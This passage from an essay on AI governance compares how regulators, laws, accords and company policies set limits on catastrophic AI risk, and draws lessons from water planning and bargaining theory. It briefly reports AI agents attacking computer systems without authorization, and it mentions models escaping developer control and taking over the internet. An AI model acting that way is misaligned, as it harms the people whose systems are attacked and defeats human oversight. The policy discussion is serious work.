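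The developer sends its framework and a report on each model to the European Commission's AI Office. The Commission can demand more information, test the model, restrict its sale and, since August 2026, fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can therefore overrule a developer, but the code sets no maximum probability for it to apply. If one developer argued for a hypothetical limit of 0.1% and another for 2%, the Commission would have to judge each argument on its merits.

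This arrangement suits a field where nobody can measure the risk well, because developers can improve their criteria as they learn. Under it, the strictness of the limit depends on what the developer proposes and how hard the regulator pushes back.

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, is more specific about the harm. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve something such as the model helping someone make a weapon capable of mass casualties, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

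A threshold of fifty casualties is far below the scale of catastrophe Anthropic has in mind. Experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey thought an AI event that kills at least 50 people was far more likely than one that kills over a tenth of humanity. A probability limit that made sense for the larger catastrophe might be impossible to meet for the smaller one.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they define their own thresholds and what they do when a model reaches them. The law itself sets no probability limit. California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework. A developer can therefore lower its legal risk by publishing a weak framework, which is easier to follow than a strict one.

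Williams and Freund note that Anthropic has written a separate compliance framework for its legal duties. Its better-known scaling policy does not use California's definition of catastrophic risk. People who want to know what Anthropic has promised the public and what a court could enforce may have to read both documents.

### Three American bills and a voluntary accord

Three proposals before the US Congress would give the federal government much more say in setting limits, but none has passed. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, each proposal would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

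| Proposal | What is distinctive about it |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Lori Trahan) | It sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Adam Schiff) | Developers need approval before they release an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators work inside AI companies, and the government can limit how fast capabilities grow |

Under the MONITOR Act, a model would stay unreleased until the government approved it, so uncertainty about the risk would count against the developer. A regulator that can only block models after finding them dangerous has to produce the evidence itself. Who bears the burden of proof can matter more than the limit itself, as the earlier example of two governments showed. The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three that would let the government regulate the speed of progress directly, but most of its measures would not take effect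 for 18 months. Under all three, officials would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable.

For now, federal policy depends on a one-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. President Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as formalizing self-regulation. The accord calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, and mentions possible future laws only vaguely.

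The accord covers who should check the companies but sets no level of risk at which they must stop. It also gives nobody the legal power to overrule a company that signed it. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, welcomed it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, but Amodei, who signed it, called it only "a start".

### International promises

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, probably contain the strictest language in any international agreement on AI. The companies promised to publish thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately reduced. They also committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

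Each company was to choose its own thresholds, with advice from its home government where appropriate, and could express them as capabilities, as estimates of risk or in other ways. At the same summit, 27 countries and the European Union agreed to work on proposals on severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Several companies published frameworks around the time of the Paris summit, but its declaration contained no common threshold, and the United States and Britain declined to sign it.

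Anthropic signed the Seoul promise, which makes no exception for what competitors do. Its current policy is hard to reconcile with that. Anthropic now says it "cannot commit" to following, on its own, the recommendations it makes for the whole industry, although they describe what it thinks would keep catastrophic risk low. No government or international body can enforce the Seoul promise, so Anthropic did not need anyone's permission to change its policy.

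Britain wants to try again during its presidency of the G20 in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, November 2026) sets out Andy Burnham's plan for a "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI. Burnham's central demand is that humans always keep control. This identifies an outcome to prevent but does not specify what counts as losing control, what probability of it is tolerable, or whose estimate of that probability governments should use.

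### Amodei's proposal to pace the frontier

Amodei has gone further than most company leaders in saying publicly how fast AI should develop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued in September that companies must improve AI's capabilities more slowly, for two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet, perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

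Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, while outside evaluators checked their work. He thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

In November, Amodei (2026) turned this into an outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Companies would have to assess risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators with roughly the same access as employees. The government could block the training or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Companies would also have to wait, "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", before using a significantly more capable model to help build later ones, and a qualified agency could extend the wait.

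If a company finished such a model on 1 March, a 60-day wait would keep it from using the model to improve a successor until the end of April. Even if building each successor took no time, the company could complete only about six rounds of self-improvement a year, or four with a 90-day wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, which would allow about 26 rounds a year.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives the AI Futures Project's median estimates of how much time these waits would gain:

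| Waiting period | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

The estimates are very uncertain, and those for the longer wait generously assume that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. If it applied only to "significantly" more capable models, a company might avoid it by making many small improvements. Anthropic's six-week training delay would gain only two or three days by the same modelling. The proposed wait would gain less than half a year, while Amodei hoped for an extra year or two. The rest of that time would have to come from an agency that extended the wait or blocked dangerous models.

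Amodei still rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and developers can make it safe. He says that the right choices can make the risks "very small", and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely.

These statements amount to two minimum requirements, a very small risk of catastrophe and a lead over authoritarian states. Amodei gives no figure for either. The promise to stop suggests that the risk limit comes first, but it depends on the judgement of Anthropic, which has already withdrawn one promise to pause. The promise also doesn't settle what Anthropic would do if it thought that building AI carefully carried a 5% risk and letting China go first carried a larger one.

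Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, try to negotiate an international slowdown, and resume only if China seemed determined to race. The disagreement is mainly about how long it will take to make superintelligent AI safe. If one or two years are enough, the United States might be able to slow down without losing its lead. Lifland expects it to take many years, much longer than any lead the country has, so a slowdown by the United States alone could not make the risk very small.

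Supporters of pacing also disagree about what to measure. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody has worked out what pacing would mean in practice. This lets opponents attack things its supporters don't want, and lets supporters claim benefits it might not bring. Anthropic plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

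OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Companies would cross each limit only after reaching a milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI. If a model gives the next piece of text a probability p, its loss on that piece is −ln p. Perplexity, the form OpenAI uses, is e raised to the average loss. A model with a perplexity of 10 is about as unsure as someone guessing among ten equally likely words, and better models have lower perplexity.

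In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded by publishing the company's loss figures. Kaplan values loss as a research tool but sees drawbacks in using it to set limits. Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could therefore stay within a limit on loss while making its models much more capable.

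OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published hours after Amodei's November essay, calls for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". The education researcher Stephen Downes (2026, *People must remain in control of the future*) thinks this amounts to having no limits. His criticism is too harsh if companies must prove their safeguards before a limit rises, as OpenAI proposes. But Parekh (2026), in a second instalment of *AI*, observes that OpenAI names no enforcer, while Amodei wants Congress to create an agency that could stop a training run. Without an enforcer, a company that wants to exceed a limit also decides whether its own safeguards are good enough.

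### Should an interested company set the pace?

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but objects to letting him shape the rules. Anthropic was leading the AI race and preparing to go public when the first essay appeared. Karpf argues that each of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic, for example by requiring competitors to adopt testing that it already does. Karpf also argues that Anthropic could revise the proposals whenever they got in its way, and the history of its promise to pause supports this second point.

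Karpf also doubts that evaluators who work inside an AI company can stay independent. Amodei compares them to bank supervisors, but the government requires banks to have supervisors and can impose heavy fines. If the AI company's backers pay the evaluators well, the evaluators have a reason to be lenient. If the evaluators earn a fraction of what the company's engineers do, they may soon apply for jobs there. Karpf compares them to Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to expose the fraud at the energy company Enron.

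Karpf thinks Amodei's November plan leaves too much to industry, while Sacks thinks it gives government too much power. Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), meaning that Anthropic would use regulation to protect itself from competition. But if a company's commercial interests make its advice on regulation suspect, they also make it a poor judge of its own safety, and the accord Sacks praised gives it that role.

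The details of the November plan count against the charge of regulatory capture. Parekh notes that the rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so they would not burden most of Anthropic's smaller competitors, although they could make it harder for a newcomer to catch up. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that states should be free to pass stronger laws in most areas, and that complying with regulation should not protect AI companies from being sued. A company that only wanted to protect itself would probably ask for the opposite. Mowshowitz supports both positions but considers even Anthropic's best safety practices "woefully inadequate".

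Defenders of company-set limits can reply that only developers know enough to set them. Developers see a new model first, and they know how they trained it and how well their safeguards work. Anthropic has made a version of this argument against wider outside review, saying that no well-established organizations exist to do it. Williams and Freund answer that Anthropic could help create such organizations by committing to use them. The argument has weakened since METR began reviewing Anthropic's risk reports with access to private data.

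A company's superior knowledge of its model does not entitle it to decide how much risk other people should bear. Aircraft manufacturers know their aircraft better than anyone, but regulators set the limit on catastrophic failures, and manufacturers have to show that they meet it. AI developers could likewise supply evidence about their models while someone else sets the limit.

Lifland thinks a government with the power to block models would have to make disputed judgement calls, because the science of risk assessment is immature, but he would still trust it more than the companies. But the government has interests of its own. All three bills would put the regulator in the Commerce Department, which is responsible for promoting American business, under a president who wants the United States to dominate AI. People in other countries would also bear the risk of a catastrophe, though they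 would have no vote under any of these arrangements.

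## Reaching a decision when the parties hold different floors

Whoever sets limits on AI will have to deal with parties who want different limits. Water planners have studied this problem among cities, farmers and ministries that share a river but can tolerate different levels of shortage.

### Evidence from water planning

*Beyond optimality* (Herman, Zeff and colleagues, 2014) studied four North Carolina water utilities that together supply well over a million customers and can send each other water in a drought. The researchers searched for the best combinations of drought measures under the expected future, then tested those combinations in many other futures. Modest changes in the climate or the economy made the results much worse. They then used an algorithm to identify which uncertainties caused each utility's failures.

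Growth in demand mattered more than the weather. If the utilities jointly cut it from about 3% a year to 2.4%, demand would rise by 27% over ten years instead of 34%. That made them much more robust and gave them less reason to quarrel. Nobody had to accept a lower floor, because slower growth made the existing floors easier to meet.

*Problem framing challenges for water systems planning under change* (Reed and Herman, 2016) lists the floors that utilities set in a regional problem of this kind. Reservoirs had to stay more than 20% full in over 99% of years, drought restrictions could apply in fewer than 20% of years, and worst-case losses had to stay below 5% of revenue. The search for a plan focused on whichever utility was doing worst. When the researchers compared several measures of robustness, only a count of the futures that met all the floors together picked a plan that satisfied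 the utilities' requirements.

The choice of floor also affects which parties seem to be in danger. In *Defining Robustness, Vulnerabilities, and Consequential Scenarios for Diverse Stakeholder Interests*, Hadjimichael, Quinn and colleagues (2020) examined hundreds of water users in Colorado's part of the Upper Colorado River Basin, where holders of older rights get water first. They ran 10,000 simulations of 105 years each, varying the river's flow, the timing of snowmelt, demand, reservoir storage and some legal rights. For each user they tried 100 floors, each setting how often a shortage of a given size could occur. The table ranks five users under three of these floors.

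| Floor applied to every user | Most robust to least robust |
|---|---|
| A 10% shortage in at most 80% of years | Large irrigator, senior irrigator, junior irrigator, mid-ranking irrigator, diversion to another basin |
| A 30% shortage in at most 30% of years | Large irrigator, junior irrigator, senior irrigator, then a tie between the other two |
| An 80% shortage in at most 10% of years | Large and senior irrigators tied, junior irrigator, diversion to another basin, mid-ranking irrigator |

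The mid-ranking irrigator met the floor in 16% of simulations when the floor allowed a 10% shortage in at most 80% of years, and in 52% when it allowed an 80% shortage in at most 20% of years. The main cause of failure also changed, from early snowmelt to low flow in dry years. Two people with different floors may therefore need different protection as well as different policies. The users did not choose these floors. The researchers laid out a grid of possible floors and compared it with each user's past shortages.

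Even when the parties agree on an aim, analysts can misrepresent it when they turn it into a formula. In *Rival framings*, Quinn, Reed and colleagues (2017) looked for ways to run the four largest reservoirs in Vietnam's Red River basin. The industry ministry wanted as much hydropower as possible, which requires full reservoirs. The agriculture ministry wanted cautious protection against floods, which requires room to catch floodwater. The researchers wrote four mathematical versions of the ministries' aims, searched for the best policies under each, and retested all the policies on a set of simulated river flows 100 times larger than the one used in the search.

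The version meant to be the most cautious judged each policy by its worst result in 50 simulations of 20 years. Several of the resulting policies failed to protect Hanoi from a flood of the size expected once in 100 years. The formula averaged flood damage over each 20-year simulation, so dry years could offset a disastrous flood. In a hypothetical example, a policy that allows no damage for 19 years and 100 units in the twentieth averages 5 units a year, so it scores better than a policy that allows 6 units every year. Another version limited the highest water level in all but the worst 1% of years. This protected Hanoi from the 100-year flood but reduced hydropower somewhat.

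### What carries over to AI

Like the water planners, AI policymakers should be wary of a single robustness score for a whole country, because it can hide the fact that a policy rarely meets one party's floor. They should also test several formulas for an aim such as "keep the risk very small". A joint slowdown shares a weakness with joint water plans. *Evaluating Implementation Uncertainties and Defining Safe Operating* warns that cooperation can worsen the problems it was supposed to solve when partners fail to carry out their part.

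Other lessons apply less well to AI. The Colorado model uses more than a century of river records, and a city that runs short of water one summer can usually prepare better for the next. AI policymakers have no comparable record and may not be able to try again after a failure.

Above all, the utilities were not trying to defeat each other. A city's full reservoir doesn't threaten its neighbour, and outsiders can check a utility's claims against its reservoir levels and accounts. Rivals in an AI race may gain by misstating their floors, and nobody can verify how large a lead a government would really tolerate. A procedure that works when everyone is honest may therefore fail between rivals.

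### Procedures for combining floors

Suppose three parts of the invented government in the worked example accept the same estimates but have different floors. The table shows the info-gap robustness of each policy for each part.

| Party | Risk limit | Required lead | Slowdown | Pacing | Racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety agency | 8% | None | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Economics ministry | 15% | 0 months | 1.00 | 2.50 | 1.50 |
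| Defence ministry | 15% | 4 months | 0 | 0.50 | 1.50 |

The agency's floor selects the slowdown, the economics ministry's selects pacing, and the defence ministry's selects racing.

The analysts could publish the results for a wide range of floors and leave the choice to others. They need only a model, a list of policies and a range of floors, so no party has to reveal its own floor. Readers can look up the floor they favour and see whether a small change would alter the recommendation. This is the most honest procedure, but the least useful to an official who has to decide soon. It can also give readers too many numbers to take in. Trying 100 floors for each of the more than 460 users in the Colorado model produces over 46,000 scores.

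If a policy has to meet every party's floor at once, its overall robustness is the lowest number in its column. Pacing scores 0.33 and the other two policies score 0, so the government would choose pacing. This rule protects whichever party has the least room for error, much as the search described by Reed and Herman did.

It also gives the strictest party a veto. If the safety agency lowered its limit from 8% to 6%, no policy would pass. A deadlock benefits whichever party prefers what happens in the meantime, so the rule can reward the least cautious party even though it seems to favour the most cautious. For example, if companies keep racing until the government decides, the defence ministry could claim that it needs a six-month lead, which would rule out pacing and let the racing it wanted continue.

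Floors that are compatible today may also be hard to keep compatible. *Collective management of environmental commons with multiple usages* (2021) studies parties who share a resource and must each keep it within their own limits indefinitely. For each party, it works out which conditions are safe, meaning that the party can always stay within its limits from there. If no condition is safe for everyone, the parties have to negotiate. But the paper proves that even a condition that is safe for each party separately may not stay safe for all of them. In its example, a mayor and a farmers' representative interpret the same observations of a lake differently, so they use different models of how it behaves. The United States and China could likewise both accept a three-month American lead but disagree about what would keep it at three months.

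**Satisfying as many parties as possible.** To avoid a veto, the government could choose the policy that meets the most floors. The analysts need a list of who counts as a party and each party's floor. With the original floors, pacing satisfies all three parties on the best estimates, and the other policies satisfy two each. If the agency's limit is 6%, all the policies tie at two parties each.

The list of parties is easy to manipulate. If the government added a second security ministry with the same floor as the first, pacing and racing would each satisfy three parties and the slowdown only two, even though nobody had changed their view. Counting parties also leaves out what happens to the losers, so two ministries that accept a 15% risk could outvote an agency that represents everyone who would bear it.

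The parties could instead negotiate a common floor, starting from their own floors and what each expects if the talks fail. Suppose the agency and the defence ministry agree on the midpoints, a risk limit of 11.5% and a required lead of two months. Pacing would then have a robustness of 1.5, compared with 0.33 for the slowdown and 0 for racing. But the agency has not become more tolerant of risk. Measured against its own 8% limit, pacing still has a robustness of only 0.33, and a report that gave only the 1.5 would omit this.

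Bargaining also favours the party that would lose least by walking away. Gold, Reed and colleagues point out that even cooperating water utilities have to deal with differences in power as well as interests.

Rivals who misstate their floors can miss a deal that both would accept. *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains* analyses software agents that declare how much their goals are worth to them before making a deal. In one case, the agents' best strategies lead to a conflict that is inefficient but stable, meaning that neither agent gains by changing its declaration alone.

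The economists Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson (1983) showed how much exaggeration to expect in a simple case, in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*. A buyer and a seller each name a price in secret. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint, and otherwise they do not trade. The same mathematics can describe two countries that negotiate over an American lead. Suppose that each country's true limit is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 12 months, and that each wants a lead as far as possible on its own side of that limit. In the standard equilibrium,

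- an American government that needs a lead of a months claims to need (2/3)a + 3, and
- a Chinese government that tolerates a lead of b months claims to tolerate (2/3)b + 1.

The claims are compatible only if b is at least three months larger than a. In the earlier example, the United States needed two months and China would tolerate four, so a three-month lead would have satisfied both. But the United States would claim to need 4.3 months and China would claim to tolerate only 3.7, so the talks would fail. Under these assumptions, talks fail in 44% of the cases where a deal is possible.

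A government that wanted only to reach its floor would have less reason to exaggerate it, because it would gain nothing from a lead beyond that. But it might still overstate its floor to get a margin for error, and its rival could not distinguish it from a government that wanted more.

A parliament or a randomly selected assembly of citizens could choose the floor before the analysts compare any policies. Dutch flood law works roughly this way. Since 2017, its goal has been that by 2050 nobody living behind the country's dikes should face more than a 1 in 100,000 chance a year of dying in a flood. Engineers then work out how strong each dike must be.

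Citizens' assemblies have sometimes chosen policies to meet a target the government had already set. In 2019 the French government asked 150 randomly selected people how to cut greenhouse-gas emissions to at least 40% below their 1990 level by 2030. For AI, an assembly would have to choose the target itself.

People who set a floor first cannot tailor it to a policy they like, but they also don't know what they will have to give up to meet it. Dutch legislators had decades of experience with dikes, whereas an assembly that chose a 0.1% limit on the risk of AI catastrophe might find that it had banned something it wanted. In Singh, Reed and Keller (2015), *Many-objective robust decision making for managing an ecosystem*, the parties state their minimums only after they have seen the trade-offs between their goals. They then know what they would give up, but they are again tempted to choose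 a floor for the sake of its result. Showing the assembly how much income they would lose and how much delay they would face under different limits, without revealing which policy would follow from each, would partly solve this. However, no national assembly can consent on behalf of people in other countries.

**Revising the floor on agreed evidence.** The parties could adopt a provisional floor and agree in advance on what evidence would change it, in which direction, and who would judge. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, shows that this can work between countries. It first required a 50% cut in the main ozone-destroying chemicals and provided for regular scientific reviews. As the evidence showed worse damage, governments agreed in 1990 to eliminate those chemicals by 2000, and in 1992 moved the date for richer countries to 1996.

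Those revisions made the limits stricter while companies were developing substitutes. Revisions that loosen a limit on AI would be more contentious, so the parties need to decide which kinds of evidence count. Evidence that catastrophe is more likely than people thought affects which policies meet a risk limit, but is no reason to tolerate more risk. Evidence about the need a floor serves can justify changing the floor. For example, a country that learned to repair its power stations' software faster could reasonably ask for a shorter lead.

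### Choosing the floor to fit the policy

An official who has already chosen a policy can often use one line of algebra to find a floor that selects it. In the worked example without a required lead, racing was the most robust policy at any risk limit above 22%. An official who favoured racing could announce a limit of 25%, run the analysis and present racing as the result.

People can have honest reasons for looking at the results before they settle on a floor. Someone might choose a 1% limit, find that it rules out policies they consider obviously safe enough, and realise that the limit was stricter than they meant. Ben-Haim allows for this when decision makers revise the floor and the policy together. The test is whether they would apply the new floor to a policy they disliked. An official who accepts a 25% risk from racing but calls a 15% risk from a slowdown intolerable is not using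 a risk limit to choose between them.

A government can make this abuse harder by publishing the floor and the reasons for it before the analysts report, and by comparing the floor with those it uses for similar dangers. Neither step will stop an official who has done the calculation privately, so outsiders also need access to the model.

Officials can also lower the floor when no policy meets it. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986, NASA had found that hot gas was eroding the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints in the booster rockets. The design did not allow for any erosion, but NASA kept flying the shuttles. It argued that there was a safety factor of three because the gas had eaten through only a third of a ring's radius. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the disaster, answered that erosion was a sign that something was wrong, and that safety could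 not be inferred from it. He also found that NASA's criteria for approving flights often developed a "gradually decreasing strictness", as each successful flight made the lower standard look reasonable.

If no policy meets the floor, either the list of policies is inadequate or the parties want incompatible things. When none of the available strategies is robust, Singh and colleagues call the result "problem falsification" and have the parties revise their goals, options or minimums. Reed and Herman's water utilities example shows why it is worth looking for new options first. The utilities could not meet their floors with drought restrictions, their existing approach, alone. They also had to transfer water between cities and use savings and insurance to cover their losses.

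The invented government could do the same. No policy met both its 5% risk limit and its requirement of a four-month lead. If faster repairs meant it needed only a two-month lead, the slowdown would meet both, though with a robustness of just 0.17. This also lowers a floor, but for a reason that would hold whichever policy benefited.

However, a search for new policies takes time, and AI companies may be racing in the meantime. The government then has to adopt a policy that fails its own test. It should report how far the policy falls short and set a date to reconsider it. If it quietly raised the limit instead, nobody would have a reason to keep looking for a better policy.

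### Is only the floor a value judgement?

One way to prevent these abuses would be to let the public choose the floor and leave everything else to experts. The chemist William Lowrance made an influential case for this kind of division of work in *Of Acceptable Risk* (1976), which treats measuring risk as a scientific activity and judging whether it is acceptable as a political one. In 1983 a committee of the US National Research Council advised regulators, in *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*, to keep a clear conceptual distinction between assessing a risk and deciding what to do about it.

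The best argument for this division is that it protects both sides. Engineers do not have to decide how many lives a benefit is worth, and a minister who wants a policy approved has to defend a looser limit in public instead of pressing the engineers for a lower estimate.

Fischhoff, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1981) made the strongest case against it in *Acceptable Risk*. They argued that people choose between options, each with its own costs, benefits and risk, so the risk they accept depends on what else is available. For example, someone might accept a policy with a 4% chance of catastrophe if the alternatives carry 7% and 12%, but reject it once a new policy offers the same benefits at 1%, even though their values haven't changed. On this view, nobody can choose the right floor without knowing the options, which experts help to identify.

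This is a serious objection to robust satisficing, because Mogensen and Thorstad's defence of it requires a floor that stays the same when the list of options changes. The objection is less damaging if the floor only screens out policies. A government could rule out any policy with a risk above 5%, compare the costs, benefits and remaining risks of the others, and would then choose the 1% policy. It would still have to justify the 5% limit, and Fischhoff and colleagues' argument implies that this requires considering what it would gain by accepting that much risk.

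They also argued that the experts' part involves value judgements. Before anyone can estimate a risk, someone has to decide which consequences to count, which options to consider and how to treat uncertainty, and those decisions can determine the answer. They examined three ways of deciding what risk is acceptable: professional judgement, formal analysis such as cost-benefit calculations, and standards inferred from the risks people already live with. They concluded that all three involve value judgements and that none is good enough to use alone.

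The philosopher Richard Rudner had given a more general version of this argument in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide how much evidence is enough, and that should depend on how bad a mistake would be. Heather Douglas gives an example in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). Pathologists who examined the same slides of rat livers at different times disagreed about how many showed cancer caused by dioxin. Counting the doubtful slides as cancer could lead to unnecessary regulation, while not counting them could leave people exposed to a poison.

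Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can report probabilities and let others decide. This is good advice for AI evaluators, who could report a 20% chance of a dangerous capability instead of declaring an AI system safe. But someone still has to choose the model, the futures and the error scales beforehand. In the Red River study, the agriculture ministry asked for caution, but a seemingly technical choice of formula affected whether Hanoi got that caution.

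Experts have no special right to set the floor, but the public cannot control the decision just by setting it. The National Research Council moved towards this view in *Understanding Risk* (1996), which recommended that analysts and the people affected work together from the start, including on how to define the problem. For AI, a government could let parties who disagree each appoint analysts to build their own version of the model, and then test every policy under every version and every party's floor. If one policy did best in every test, the parties could adopt it without agreeing on a model or a floor. Otherwise, they would at least know whether they disagreed about the model's formula, which most of them had never seen, or about the floor.
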